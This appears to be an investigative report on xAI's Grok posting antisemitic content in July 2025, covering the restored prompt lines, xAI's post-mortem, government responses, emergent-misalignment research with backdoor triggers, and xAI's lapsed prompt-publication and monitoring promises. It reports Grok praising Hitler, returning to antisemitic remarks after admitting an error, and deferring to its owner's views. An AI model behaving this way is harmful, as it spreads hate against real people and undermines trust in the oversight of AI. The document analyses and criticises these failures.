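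The second was the passage that begins "You are extremely skeptical", which matches the prompt xAI published on 16 May. xAI had therefore publicly endorsed at least some of the deprecated text less than two months earlier. However, Willison could not find the line about offending people in the history of the published prompts.

### Two sets of instructions

Many accounts of the incident merge the instructions of 6 July with those of 7 July. Reporters writing on 8 and 9 July could see only the published prompt, which seemed to explain the posts. NPR, for example, attributed Grok's behavior to the instruction about politically incorrect claims. Nobody outside xAI knew about the restored instructions until the company described them several days later.

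xAI chose the lines of 6 July, published them and left them in place for two days. It says the restored lines came back by accident and stayed for 16 hours. The reply bot was presumably working under both sets on 8 July, since the deprecated code added its instructions to the existing input and xAI did not delete the "politically incorrect" line until that night. The two sets pushed in a similar direction, so a single reply can't show which of them caused it.

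In its post-mortem, xAI blamed only the restored lines. But it had removed its own published line within hours of the shutdown, so someone at the company evidently suspected that line at the time. The ablations may later have shown that it wasn't a cause, but xAI didn't publish the results. A separate question is whether the old instructions could have produced these posts without the new prompt or the model's training contributing, and thezvi doubted that a prompt could do it alone.

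xAI listed several repairs. It deleted the restored instructions and "refactored", meaning restructured, the whole system to prevent further abuse. It then tested the bot on simulated versions of the threads that had set off the bad replies. It also reported adding monitoring tools and new checks before release, and promised to publish the new system prompt on GitHub.

Rerunning the threads is the right test for this failure. However, xAI said it already tested the bot before releasing changes, including trials of its prompt against the range of "personas" found on X. It didn't specify whether those tests failed to cover the change to the surrounding code, or covered it and missed the problem.

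### The responses in Turkey, Poland and Congress

Turkey acted first, over different posts. Grok had written vulgar replies in Turkish about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his late mother, and had insulted Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. On 9 July a criminal court in Ankara ordered a block on the grounds that Grok had insulted both men and religious values. Ankara prosecutors also opened an investigation, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X's AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe*.

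News agencies disagreed about how much the court had blocked. AP's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* (2025) describes a ban on access to Grok from Turkey, while Reuters' *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments* (2025) mentions a block on only some of its content. The narrower version is probably right, since Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that Yaman Akdeniz, a specialist in internet law at Istanbul Bilgi University, put the number of blocked posts at about 50. Even so, the order made Turkey the first country to officially censor Grok.

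Poland had a similar grievance but took it to the European Commission. Polish users had provoked Grok into calling Prime Minister Donald Tusk a traitor, along with several obscenities that Polskie Radio quotes. On 9 July Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister and minister of digital affairs, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, about both the insults and the antisemitic posts. He asked the Commission to investigate an alleged breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*.

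PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model* reports that Gawkowski told the press he was "disgusted" and warned that Poland could ban X. He blamed Musk for lifting Grok's restrictions. Grok had encouraged that view by telling a Polish fact-checker that Musk's Friday update had made it "more 'based' and right-wing", but this is weak evidence because it was another case of the chatbot explaining its own behavior.

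The Anti-Defamation League, a US Jewish civil rights group that had defended Musk earlier in the year, called Grok's update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X on 9 July but did not give Grok's posts as a reason.

Fourteen senators and two members of the House of Representatives signed the letter from Congress. Most were Democrats, but the Republicans James Lankford and Christopher Smith also signed. The lawmakers asked which tests xAI runs before it updates Grok, whether any of them check for antisemitism or the promotion of violence against Jews, and whether those tests had shown any warning signs before the May and July updates. They also asked whether xAI planned a version of Grok, such as a "conspiracy" edition, in which antisemitic comments would count as a feature.

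The lawmakers' most pointed question was about the checks on prompt changes that xAI had promised in May. They asked which ones it had actually introduced. A review that covered only prompt edits would have missed the restored instructions, because they reached the bot through a code change.

The lawmakers set a deadline of 11 August, but xAI does not appear to have answered them publicly. NPR, Saeedy and Czopek had all asked the company for comment in the first days and received no reply. The post-mortem of 12 July covers part of the question about testing, in general terms, but leaves out what became of the measures xAI promised in May.

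## Was the fault in the instructions, the model or the company?

In its post-mortem of 12 July, xAI wrote that the faulty update was "independent of the underlying language model". This is literally true but not very informative, since the update changed only the text that the model received. But many readers would infer more from it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* summarized xAI as blaming a faulty system prompt rather than the model, and as calling the episode an isolated incident. This reading implies that the model was sound and that other chatbots would have behaved much the same given the same instructions. xAI published no evidence for this stronger claim.

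Critics offered two other explanations. One is that Grok's training had left it unusually easy to push into extremism, and the other is that xAI wanted edgier answers and tested too little before releasing them. The three lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | If xAI removes the lines | If another company's model gets the lines | In the rest of Grok's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | The hateful posts stop | It posts much the same things | Few failures without a bad instruction behind them |
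| A model that is easy to push | The worst posts stop, but users can still draw out similar ones | It mostly refuses | Failures that no instruction asked for |
| A company that wanted edginess and tested too little | Other failures follow, with other technical causes | No particular prediction | Errors that lean the way the company wanted and that simple tests would have caught |

A fault in the company is compatible with a fault in the instructions or the model, since it would explain why bad instructions or a weak model reached the public.

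### The evidence for the instructions

The timing supports xAI's account. The code change went live at about 11 PM in California, which was 8 AM on Tuesday in Warsaw. Polish users noticed a difference that morning, according to *MechaHitler*, a video documentary by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Grok was writing obscenities about Polish politicians, although it had stayed neutral the day before when users provoked it. This is close to a natural experiment, because the users and their questions were similar on both days but the code had changed.

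Another point in xAI's favor is that, by all reports, only the public bot had gone wrong, and not the Grok that people used privately, as thezvi wrote. If the same model ran both, the cause must be something only the public bot received, such as its instructions or the threads it was reading. But xAI hasn't confirmed that the model was the same.

xAI's main evidence was what it called "multiple ablations and experiments", in the statement that Willison preserved. Suppose that engineers removed the three lines it blamed and the hateful replies stopped. They would have shown that the lines were necessary for the behavior, given everything else about the system. They wouldn't have shown that the lines were sufficient with a different model. Taking away a match prevents a gas explosion, but it doesn't prove that the gas was harmless.

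The restored lines also can't have caused Grok's answers about Jewish studio executives, which came before the code change, but they may have caused its praise of Hitler, which was much worse.

Knowing whether the restored lines had been in public use before would help locate the fault. 80,000 Hours describes them as a shelved prompt that xAI never meant to release, while xAI's word "deprecated" usually describes something that was once in use. If an earlier Grok had run on the same text for weeks without praising Hitler, something else must have changed by July, either in the model or in the rest of the prompt.

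### The New York Times test

The *New York Times* ran the most systematic outside test of how Grok's instructions affect its answers. Its reporters used xAI's programming interface to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. To recreate how earlier versions would have answered, they supplied the system prompts xAI had used at different times. Asked about political violence, Grok blamed the left under the 6 July prompt, but under the 16 May prompt it refused to answer "without neutral statistics", according to The Decoder.

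By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers, or at least 21 of the 41, had shifted to the right. But about a third had moved to the left, most of them on subjects such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage reproduced in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

The shift was also uneven. Just after the antisemitic posts, an update moved Grok's answers sharply to the left, and xAI reversed this within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. On 8 July Grok said that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but three days later it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

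If the reporters used one model throughout, only the prompts can explain these differences. The test is therefore good evidence that a few sentences can change Grok's politics a great deal. It is also evidence that xAI couldn't control such changes precisely, since a third of the answers moved left, and nobody who wanted a more conservative chatbot would have intended that.

The *Times* also tried a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the slant in the public version comes from deliberate choices by xAI, which seems right for the political slant. But a model that is neutral by default can still be easy to steer away from neutrality, and that susceptibility matters more for 8 July.

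The test has other limits. Forty-one survey questions about policy can't show whether Grok will praise Hitler when replying to a neo-Nazi's post. The reporters recreated old prompts, but they couldn't recreate the threads, the search results, or any earlier weights that xAI had since replaced. They also needed to know what the prompts were, and xAI's published copy didn't always match the one in use, including on the night of 7 July.

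### Johnston's objection

xAI said Grok had echoed the extremist posts around it. The historian Angus Johnston rejected this account because Grok had introduced antisemitic content that no user had prompted. Echoing would not explain antisemitic posts by Grok in a thread that had contained none.

The thread about "Cindy Steinberg" fits Johnston's description. The troll's post didn't attack Jews, and Grok itself brought up the surname. Users also told Grok that it had misidentified the woman in the picture. CBS News reports that Grok admitted the mistake several times and then went back to antisemitic remarks about Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation. This is hard to reconcile with Musk's explanation that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", because a merely compliant bot would have dropped the subject when people objected.

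Part of xAI's account is still credible, however. The other instructions blamed in its post-mortem, such as the one about being engaging, would encourage Grok to add something provocative. The thread was also less innocent than it looked, because 80,000 Hours says the troll had invented a deliberately Jewish-sounding name. The screenshots may also omit hidden instructions or posts that Grok retrieved, so "unprompted" can only mean that nobody visibly asked.

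Even so, none of the three lines mentions Jews. They prescribe an attitude, and a model could be engaging and offensive about that post in many ways, such as by mocking the troll. The antisemitic trope must have come from somewhere else, which leaves the training data and whatever posts Grok retrieved. The writer Byrne Hobart, whom thezvi quotes, pointed out that people rarely write that someone's surname doesn't affect how they feel about that person. Text that comments on surnames therefore comes disproportionately from bigots. A model asked to say something edgy about a name may imitate what such people write, unless later training prevents this.

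Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he wasn't surprised by the toxic posts, because companies initially train such models on unfiltered online data. xAI's competitors do this too, so the companies should be compared on how well their later training prevents such posts when prompts push the model toward them.

### Would another model have done the same?

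An obvious test is to give the blamed instructions to other companies' models and see what they write. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, although xAI released the text of the instructions and the test would cost little. Without it, there are only opinions, such as thezvi's. He was "very confident" that adding the line about political incorrectness to the system prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. He wrote this before xAI disclosed the restored lines, so his prediction applies to a milder prompt than the one Grok had.

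Models can respond very differently to the same pressure. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023) describes a procedure of repeatedly asking a model to make a hostile statement more toxic. Several models called for the extermination or deportation of Jews, and some denied the Holocaust, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 resisted the same procedure. xAI could fairly say that Grok was not the first language model to write such things. But some companies had models that resisted this kind of pressure two years before July 2025, which makes it harder to argue that any model would have done the same as Grok.

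Later tests of Grok support the same conclusion, though none tests the model in isolation. After the July posts, a CNN correspondent asked Grok 4 to adopt a white nationalist tone and say whether people should be careful around Jews. Grok said they should and called Jews "the ultimate string-pullers", as Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment* reports. CNN repeated the experiment over several days before Grok stopped responding this way. Although the correspondent's explicit request for the tone made these answers easier to elicit than the 8 July posts, Grok could have declined.

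The Anti-Defamation League tested six chatbots between August and October 2025, in more than 25,000 chats meant to resemble those of an average user. According to The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*, Grok came last with 21 points. Llama scored 31, and Anthropic's Claude came first with 80. These scores combine the effects of each product's weights, prompts and filters. They mainly measure how well a chatbot recognizes hateful material, which is related to, but not the same as, whether it writes such material itself.

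Migliarini and colleagues collected Grok's replies on X. Software flagged 366 of them, or 0.09%, as toxic, and three annotators read all 366. Few were spontaneous, and most followed a requested persona or a user's own profanity. One flagged reply, datable to 17 March from its contents, insults a user while correctly explaining why a Pentagon web page had vanished and come back. Grok could therefore mirror a user's tone months before the 16 hours in July, although its regular prompt may have encouraged this too.

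Outsiders can learn little about the worst day from the same data. The collection covers July, yet the software found no threats or identity attacks in it. The researchers sampled about half as many conversations in July as in most other months, and they warn that X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them.

### Could training have made Grok broadly worse?

Research on emergent misalignment has found that training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The examples contained nothing about politics, but the finetuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a chosen set of unrelated questions, and some expressed admiration for leading Nazis.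 The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as teaching a class.

A plausible interpretation is that the model learned to play a malicious character and then played it everywhere. Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers found support for this in a pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona". They also produced the effect with other bad training material, including incorrect health advice.

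People understandably thought of this research in July, after Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect" training material. If xAI had finetuned Grok on such material, the model might have learned a much nastier character than anyone intended. thezvi considered this a serious possibility and guessed that some kind of finetuning had contributed.

Nobody has shown that emergent misalignment happened to Grok, and xAI hasn't disclosed what finetuning, if any, it did before 4 July. Emergent misalignment is a change in the weights, so it should also have appeared in private conversations and continued after xAI removed the restored lines. The reports about private Grok count against this explanation, unless the private and public versions used different models. Betley and colleagues' work weakens this objection, because they also trained a model to misbehave only when a trigger appeared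 in its input. A misaligned model can therefore look normal until it receives the right text, though there is no evidence that xAI's lines worked as such a trigger.

The public bot may have been running a new model. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the July update was probably a "soft launch" of Grok 4, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Ringer expected a real fix to require retraining. 80,000 Hours also reports "decent evidence" that xAI had quietly introduced a reasoning model that weekend. If so, xAI changed the model and the instructions within a few days of each other, and a bad combination of the two could explain the difference between Monday and Tuesday.

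### How Grok 4 came to search for Musk's opinions

Soon after its release on 9 July, Grok 4 often looked up Musk's opinion when users asked for its own on a controversial subject, although no published instruction required this. Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The log of its reasoning showed a search of X restricted to posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Other users found similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but a question about the best type of mango didn't lead to one.

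The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that xAI's prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all parties to a dispute. Willison's explanation was that Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used Musk's views to work out its own. When he replaced "Who do you" with "Who should one" in the question, Grok consulted a range of sources and compared the arguments in a table, which supports his explanation.

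xAI's statement of 15 July largely confirmed this, adding that Grok 4 turned to such searches because it reasoned that an AI has no opinion of its own. 80,000 Hours is therefore wrong to say that xAI never explained these searches, though its conclusion that they took the company by surprise fits what xAI said.

The surname problem had a similar origin. The restored instructions were gone by the time Grok 4 picked up "MechaHitler" from its search results, but those results now included the publicity the instructions had caused. xAI could hardly have caught this in early testing, because the meme was one day old when Grok 4 came out. But it could have caught the searches for Musk's views by asking Grok 4 a few political questions and reading the logs.

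On 15 July xAI dealt with both problems by editing prompts. The new line about independent analysis also ruled out answers based on "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Willison (2025) found a separate edit for questions about Grok's identity. It said that third-party sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" and told Grok to avoid searching them. xAI later added "even when asked", presumably because some users had told Grok to search anyway.

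xAI knew that these edits treated only the symptoms. Two days earlier, a developer had written in a comment in the prompt that the reliance on Musk's views was not the desired policy, and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The day before that comment, xAI had called the antisemitism independent of the model. The two failures are different, and xAI may have been right to give them different causes. But the searches show that Grok could misbehave without a bad instruction, because of how its training led it to handle an ordinary question.

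### A company that wanted edgier answers

xAI's own people didn't consistently blame the instructions. On 8 July the @grok account announced that xAI could "update the model where training could be improved", in words that thezvi preserves. Musk then spoke of "a system prompt regression that allowed people to manipulate Grok", as PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* records, a regression being an update that breaks something that used to work. A few hours after the reply bot came back online, according to 80,000 Hours, he said that xAI was giving up on solving the problem with a better prompt. He had spent several hours on it and found it too hard to prevent another MechaHitler without making Grok "woke". If that is right, the underlying model was part of the problem.

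xAI wanted a bot that would offend people on the left without praising Hitler. That is much harder than only avoiding hate speech, which a company could attempt with a cautious prompt written in a few minutes. Roon, a pseudonymous AI researcher quoted by thezvi, argued that a company needs thousands of carefully chosen training examples to give a model a different political outlook. Prompting is quicker, but in his view it turns the model into a "bundle of internal contradictions". Grok's mix of partisan answers in early July fits that description.

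xAI's behavior after the incident fits this reading. Grok 4 came out with a line much like the one about "politically incorrect" claims that xAI had just deleted from the reply bot's prompt, and The Decoder reports that xAI brought back an earlier prompt with that permission on 15 July. Perhaps the ablations had cleared the line. Otherwise xAI accepted a known risk because it wanted the answers that the line produced.

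The evidence about testing is weaker. 80,000 Hours calculates from Musk's posts that xAI released Grok 4 within about a week of finishing its training, and infers that there was little time for safety tests. It also quotes Igor Babuschkin, who had left the company by then, on the "maniacal sense of urgency" that Musk created. Neither point shows which tests xAI ran on the reply bot. Nobody at xAI can have wanted Grok to praise Hitler the day before the company's biggest product launch, and in hindsight almost any failure can be explained as carelessness.

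The restored lines probably set off the worst posts, and xAI deserves some credit for finding those lines. The claim that the model played no part is much weaker, because the antisemitism came from Grok and had already begun to appear the day before. The preference for edgy answers explains why xAI had written such instructions.

### What outsiders could test, and what they couldn't

Outsiders could answer much of this question by testing Grok and another company's model, each with and without the restored lines. They could run each version many times on a few hundred realistic threads, some hateful and some ordinary, and count the antisemitic replies. If the other model failed about as often as Grok when both had the lines, xAI's stronger claim would be right. If it mostly refused, the difference would lie in Grok's training. Testing the lines of 6 July as well would show whether they made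 things worse. The main obstacle is access to the model that was in use that week. xAI would have to keep offering it, and outsiders don't know for certain which model it was.

Only xAI's records can identify that model. They would also show what finetuning it had received since June, whether the deprecated lines had ever been live before, and which posts Grok had retrieved when it wrote about Steinberg's surname. One question in the U.S. Senate letter was whether xAI had followed a different process for the 4 July release than for its other updates. No experiment can answer that, because it concerns decisions inside the company. For the dispute about the model, the most useful records to publish would be the results of xAI's ablation tests, because they would show how many hateful replies remained after the three lines were removed.

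## Did xAI keep the promises it made after the incidents?

xAI has kept those records private. But after each incident it also announced remedies, and outsiders can check some of them. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement of 15 May 2025, in which xAI made three promises:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that the public could "review them and give feedback to every prompt change".
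- It would add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review".
- It would put a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

In July xAI mostly reported repairs it had already made. It said it had deleted the restored instructions, removed the deprecated code that inserted them, restructured the system, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. It also promised to publish the reply bot's new prompt.

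Publishing prompts is the only one of these remedies that leaves a dated public record, so it is the best available test of whether xAI keeps its promises.

### Six months of published prompts

xAI uploaded the first prompts within a day of its May statement. The repository, called grok-prompts, contains templates, which are files of fixed text with slots that software fills in for each request. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, noted that July that xAI had promised regular updates. By November, according to the Future of Life Institute, the repository covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the reply bot and a feature on X called Grok Explain. It also included short texts that xAI inserts into requests from developers who use its programming interface.

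For a while xAI was reasonably good about publishing Grok's prompts. It uploaded the rewritten prompt of 6 July, so reporters could write about the "politically incorrect" line the next day. When it edited Grok 4's prompts on 15 July to stop the searches for Musk's views, it pointed people to GitHub for the details, and Willison could link to the exact changes in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*.

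But the published copy was wrong on the night of the antisemitic posts. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that no version in the repository's history contained the sentence about not being afraid to offend politically correct people, which xAI named as a cause of the posts. He concluded that xAI's manual process for updating the repository was "clearly not adequate for the job". Jeremy Howard, who teaches machine learning, made the same complaint in *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News.

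The gap may have an innocent explanation. The restored text was old, and if xAI had stopped using it before opening the repository in May, the company would have had no reason to publish it. Nothing suggests that staff hid it. Still, the gap misled people who checked GitHub to find out what had gone wrong. On 10 July Willison guessed that the "politically incorrect" line and the one about media bias were to blame. He corrected this two days later, after xAI's post-mortem came out.

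Uploading more diligently wouldn't necessarily have helped. Code added the old lines to Grok's input, so the template on GitHub could have been up to date and still not matched that input.

People can sometimes check a published prompt by persuading the chatbot to repeat the one it has. In the Hacker News discussion, Willison said he trusted prompts obtained this way mainly because people using different tricks get the same text and language models are very good at repeating what they have just read. Another participant objected that a prompt could contain a decoy to show to anyone who asked. Willison thought somebody would eventually expose such a trick, which seems right for a popular chatbot over several weeks. His argument is much weaker for an edit that lasts less than a day, because there may be only one or two extracted copies to compare.

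That discussion began because Grok 4 Heavy, available only to subscribers paying $300 a month, seemed to be blocking requests for its prompt. Blocking them would have contradicted Igor Babuschkin's claim that xAI deliberately leaves its prompts unprotected. Howard was sure the blocking was intentional, but Willison later added that it might be a display bug, so the incident is weak evidence of a change in policy.

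### The updates stop

In September 2026, SpaceXAI's GitHub page listed the last update to grok-prompts as 18 November 2025. An independent tracker, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, likewise listed the last change as six months earlier in late May 2026, and it listed the maintainers' responsiveness as "Inactive".

The last update came one day after xAI released Grok 4.1, so it may have included that model's prompts. SpaceXSI's *Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) includes a dated list of the company's announcements, and these are the main text models on it since then:

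| Date | Model |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
| 16 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 |
| 12 August 2026 | Grok 4.6 |
| 21 September 2026 | Grok 4.7 |

The list leaves out Grok 4.20, for which xAI published a system card in 2026, and includes several voice models and a coding model. The most relevant entry is probably the one for 22 July 2026, when xAI brought Grok 4.5 to its website, phone apps and X, because xAI had set up the repository to cover Grok in those places.

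xAI could have kept the same prompts throughout, in which case there would have been nothing to upload. This is hard to believe. By July 2025 one of the Grok 4 prompt files already had "v8" in its name, which suggests frequent revision, and new models usually need new instructions. *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection of prompts from various companies' chatbots, includes a set for "Grok 4.2", apparently the same model as Grok 4.20, with instructions for different personalities. Outsiders have therefore gone back to relying on leaks, the situation that publication was supposed to end.

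xAI was still using GitHub and updated three of its other repositories on 10 September 2026, including the one for X's feed algorithm. It did not mention an end to prompt publication in any of its listed announcements, and the prompt repository's description still reads "Prompts for our Grok chat assistant and the `@grok` bot on X". A visitor who doesn't check the date could easily mistake the 2025 text for the current version.

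xAI has done no better on its promise about feedback. The page from September 2026 lists 66 open issues, which are comments or complaints from users, and 27 proposed changes that nobody had accepted or closed. People can give feedback, which is all xAI promised, but they can't give it on "every prompt change" if the public can't see the changes.

xAI kept its promise for about six months and then, unless its prompts stayed the same, broke it for nearly ten. This makes Grok harder for outsiders to test. The *New York Times* could compare Grok's politics under different prompts in July 2025 because it had their text. Nobody can repeat that test for Grok 4.5 with an official prompt.

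### How other companies compare

xAI does deserve credit for publishing its prompts at all. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies and found that only xAI and Anthropic published the system prompts of their chatbots. It found no transparency about them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. A company that has promised nothing can't break its promise, and it would be odd to rank OpenAI above xAI here because its prompts were secret from the start.

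In some respects xAI's version was better than Anthropic's. It included text for the programming interface, whereas Anthropic's published prompts apply only to its website and mobile apps. GitHub also keeps every earlier version of a file, so readers can see which words changed. Anthropic lists its prompts on a web page, and Willison had to use a coding tool to split that page into separate files before he could compare them as easily. He has also found that Anthropic leaves out descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

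However, the Institute was too generous to xAI when it wrote that the company regularly releases "the full text" of the prompts it uses. That wasn't true of the reply bot on 8 July.

Anthropic has been more consistent, publishing its prompts since 2024 and adding more as it released new models. In April 2026 Willison called it "the only major AI lab" to publish the prompts for its chat products. He probably hadn't forgotten xAI's repository, since he had written about it several times. He may have excluded it because xAI had stopped updating it, or he may not have considered xAI a major lab. The Institute's finding describes xAI in the month it last updated the repository, when its record was at its best.

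### Can an employee still change the prompt alone?

The promise to add checks on prompt changes is much harder to assess, because only xAI has the direct evidence. The company never described the new checks. It also doesn't seem to have explained how the May edit got past review, so outsiders can't judge whether the new checks would stop a similar edit.

xAI doesn't appear to have answered the lawmakers' question about those checks in public. Jacky Rosen, whose signature came first on their letter, later questioned a White House official about the government's use of Grok. The account of that hearing in Office of Senator Jacky Rosen's *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit* complains of "a lack of accountability from xAI". This doesn't prove that xAI never replied privately, but it is hardly how a senator's office would describe a company that had answered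 her questions well.

xAI could argue that it kept this promise even in July. On its account, nobody edited the prompt without review that time, because an update to other software brought the old lines back. No further unauthorized prompt edit seems to have come to light since May 2025 either, though a subtle one might go unnoticed.

But this defense depends on a very narrow reading of the promise. The text the model receives affects users, however it gets there. If xAI's new checks covered only the prompt file, an engineer could still add eleven instructions to Grok's input, on purpose or by accident, by changing the code around that file. A simple automatic comparison would have revealed the restored instructions. Before an update goes live, software can assemble the full input for a few sample posts under the old and new code and highlight any difference. A reviewer could then have asked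 why the instructions were there without having to predict their effect on the model.

### A monitoring team and a fault that lasted 16 hours

xAI promised the monitoring team for the case in which "all other measures fail", and that case arose less than eight weeks later. If Grok was replying about as often as it did that autumn, it wrote some 200,000 replies in the 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off, most of them presumably harmless.

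xAI says it noticed the bad replies "on the morning of July 8". The fault had begun at the start of the night in California, when a round-the-clock team is most useful because other staff are asleep. It was already morning in Poland, where users noticed the change within hours. Either nobody at xAI was watching, or the people watching did not recognize a problem for several hours.

The monitoring team may not have existed yet, since xAI wrote in May only that it was "putting in place" such a group and gave no date. The best evidence that anyone was on duty is very weak: a post in which Grok joked about a whole team watching it. If the team did exist, it may have been unable to read Polish or Turkish, or it may have treated each complaint as a separate case of a user provoking the bot. Its members may also have seen the problem but lacked the authority to turn off Elon Musk's product. These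 explanations point to different weaknesses, and xAI's post-mortem didn't mention the team.

After the May incident, xAI promised a monitoring team so that it could respond faster, but there is no sign that it did so in July, when the team should have been working. In May, Grok stopped writing about South Africa on the same day that users noticed, according to MLOps Community's *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong* (2025), a post-mortem by outsiders. Two incidents are too few to measure a trend, and the July replies were harder to spot than a lecture on South Africa under a question about HBO, because they depended more on the thread.

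When xAI did act, it responded strongly by switching off the whole reply bot instead of continuing to delete individual posts. The July thread, as *groks instructies* reproduces it, also says that xAI added "observability systems", tools that let engineers see what a live system is doing. Adding them is a sensible response to finding out too late, but xAI gave no details that would let anyone test the claim.

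### The repairs of July

xAI probably did delete the restored instructions. It had every reason to, and the work would have taken minutes. Removing the code that inserted them is the more important repair, because otherwise the same route could carry some other forgotten text into Grok's input. Engadget reports that xAI claimed to have done this too. Outsiders can't confirm it, since none of the company's nine public repositories appears to contain the code that assembles the reply bot's requests.

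xAI's claim to have "refactored the entire system" deserves more caution because the company made it less than four days after disabling the bot. Engineers can rewrite the prompt-building code in that time, but fully restructuring software that handles hundreds of thousands of requests a day would normally take longer and need careful testing. xAI may have used "entire system" to mean only the prompt-building code.

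### What would make the remedy checkable?

If an employee again edited the reply bot's prompt at 3:15 AM without permission, the copy on GitHub would stay the same, because xAI updates it manually and the person who bypassed review would have no reason to upload the new text. Outsiders would learn about the edit from Grok's replies, as they did in May 2025, and the public copy would mislead them by still showing the old prompt.

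Willison proposed that the repository update automatically whenever xAI puts a new prompt into service. The employee's sentence would then appear on GitHub within minutes, with a time stamp. This might deter some people, and it would make the cause much easier to find. But users would already be getting the altered replies, and few people read GitHub at that hour. Publication helps people detect a bad edit, but preventing one would require xAI's servers to reject any prompt that a second authorized person hasn't approved, including prompts from senior staff.

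One participant in the Hacker News discussion thought xAI would consider automatic publication "too risky". A company might reasonably worry about revealing unreleased features, and a short delay in publishing instructions that mention them would do little harm. Fear of the public seeing an embarrassing instruction is a weaker objection, because automatic publication is meant to reveal such instructions.

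The developer would also have to publish everything it adds to the model's input except users' posts and search results. Otherwise the July failure could happen again even if the published template were up to date. The European Union's code of practice for AI is less demanding here. Under the measure that the Future of Life Institute quotes, signatories include the system prompt in a report on each model. Such a report can record the approved prompt but will not show an unauthorized edit that lasts one night.

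A record of approvals would show how one person's text got through, which xAI left unexplained in May. For each change, xAI could publish when it was proposed, which role approved it, and which tests it passed, without naming anyone. GitHub has tools for this, but they help only if a company does its work there. In July 2026, for example, xAI published the source code of its coding agent, Grok Build, to regain trust after researchers discovered that the agent was uploading users' files to the company's cloud storage (The Decoder, *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach*). It released about 844,530 lines in one batch. *xAI a publié le code source de l'agent de codage IA* (2026) notes that the release contained no history and no record of proposed changes, so readers could see what the code did but not who had approved the uploads.

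That release usefully went further than grok-prompts by including the code that assembles the model's input. Users can also build the program from the published source and run it on their own computers, so they know which version they have. Users can't do this with the reply bot, which runs on xAI's servers. xAI could attach a version number to every reply, but outsiders would still have to trust that the number was right.

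An independent party would therefore have to compare the published prompt with the live one, preferably at unannounced times. Musk has accepted this idea for X. According to RSE Magazine's *Grok Build* (2026), he promised on 15 July 2026 to publish all of X's source code after a security review and to invite outside auditors to confirm that it matches what X runs. The magazine was skeptical because he had promised monthly updates to X's published code that January, and none had appeared in six months. xAI did update its repository for X's feed algorithm that September. Musk's promise didn't mention Grok's prompts, although the software that passes tagged posts to Grok could reasonably count as part of X.

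## What did xAI's safety documents commit it to?

After the incidents, xAI mostly made promises about Grok's prompts and monitoring. It had made broader safety promises since May 2024, first in an international agreement and then in successive versions of its own safety framework. How much xAI is committed to depends heavily on the verbs in these promises, because it "will" do some things, "intends" to do others, and "may" do many more.

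### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including xAI, agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced that May. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not mitigate such risks. According to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories also agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, the uses that are inappropriate, and the results of their risk assessments.

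The commitments were voluntary, but they included a deadline for a public document, which is easy to check. xAI met it only minimally, by publishing a draft around 10 February 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most signatories, including xAI, Meta and Mistral AI, had not delivered everything they promised (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025).

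### A draft for models that did not exist yet

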